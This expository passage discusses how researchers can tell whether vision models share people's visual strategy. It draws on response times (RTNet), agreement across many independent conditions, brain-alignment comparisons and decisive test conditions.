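More detailed claims about strategy usually need evidence beyond which answers were right or wrong. Quicksort and Mergesort return the same sorted list, but their running times can distinguish them, because a simple version of Quicksort slows down badly on a list that is already in order and Mergesort does not. Response times can distinguish vision models in a similar way, since people, unlike standard CNNs, take longer on hard images.

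Rafiei and colleagues built a network, RTNet, that processes an image repeatedly with slightly different random weights and adds up the evidence until one answer reaches a threshold. Like people, it took longer over hard images, and it gave different answers to the same image 20 percent of the time. Its accuracy, response times and confidence for individual images correlated with people's. A match on all three is harder to explain by shared difficulty than a match on errors alone, though hard images could still make any sensible system slower and less confident.

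### Why many new conditions count for more

A model that uses a different strategy from people may still match them in one condition because the images are hard for everyone, or because two cues give the same answer. It is less likely to match them in many conditions that affect the cues differently. For example, if it has an even chance of matching people in each of ten independent conditions, its chance of matching them in all ten is 1 in 1,024. A model that shares people's strategy should match them in nearly all ten, if the test allows for noise.

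Errors shared with people across several conditions are strong evidence of a shared strategy only if the conditions differ in kind and are new to the model. Ten strengths of blur would not be independent tests, because whatever allowed the model to match people at one strength would probably help at the next. If researchers train a network on human responses to silhouettes, or choose it from fifty candidates because it did well on them, its high score on silhouettes is weak evidence, even if the score is accurate.

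Brain research has a similar problem with single scores. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain recordings from ten people watching short videos. For most brain regions, several very different models matched the recordings about as well as the best one. The paper then tested whether a model of a region also reproduced the pattern of how closely that region resembles each of the others. These patterns were very stable from one person to another, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them, and models that had tied on the single score differed sharply on this test.

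A single condition can still be decisive if the strategies would lead to opposite responses. Removing texture distinguishes the shape observer from the texture observer, while testing them on a thousand more faint photographs would not. Controversial stimuli apply the same idea to whole networks by using images that the networks classify differently. Researchers therefore learn most from conditions in which a model with a different strategy would probably fail, and adding conditions helps to the extent that each rules out a strategy the others did not.
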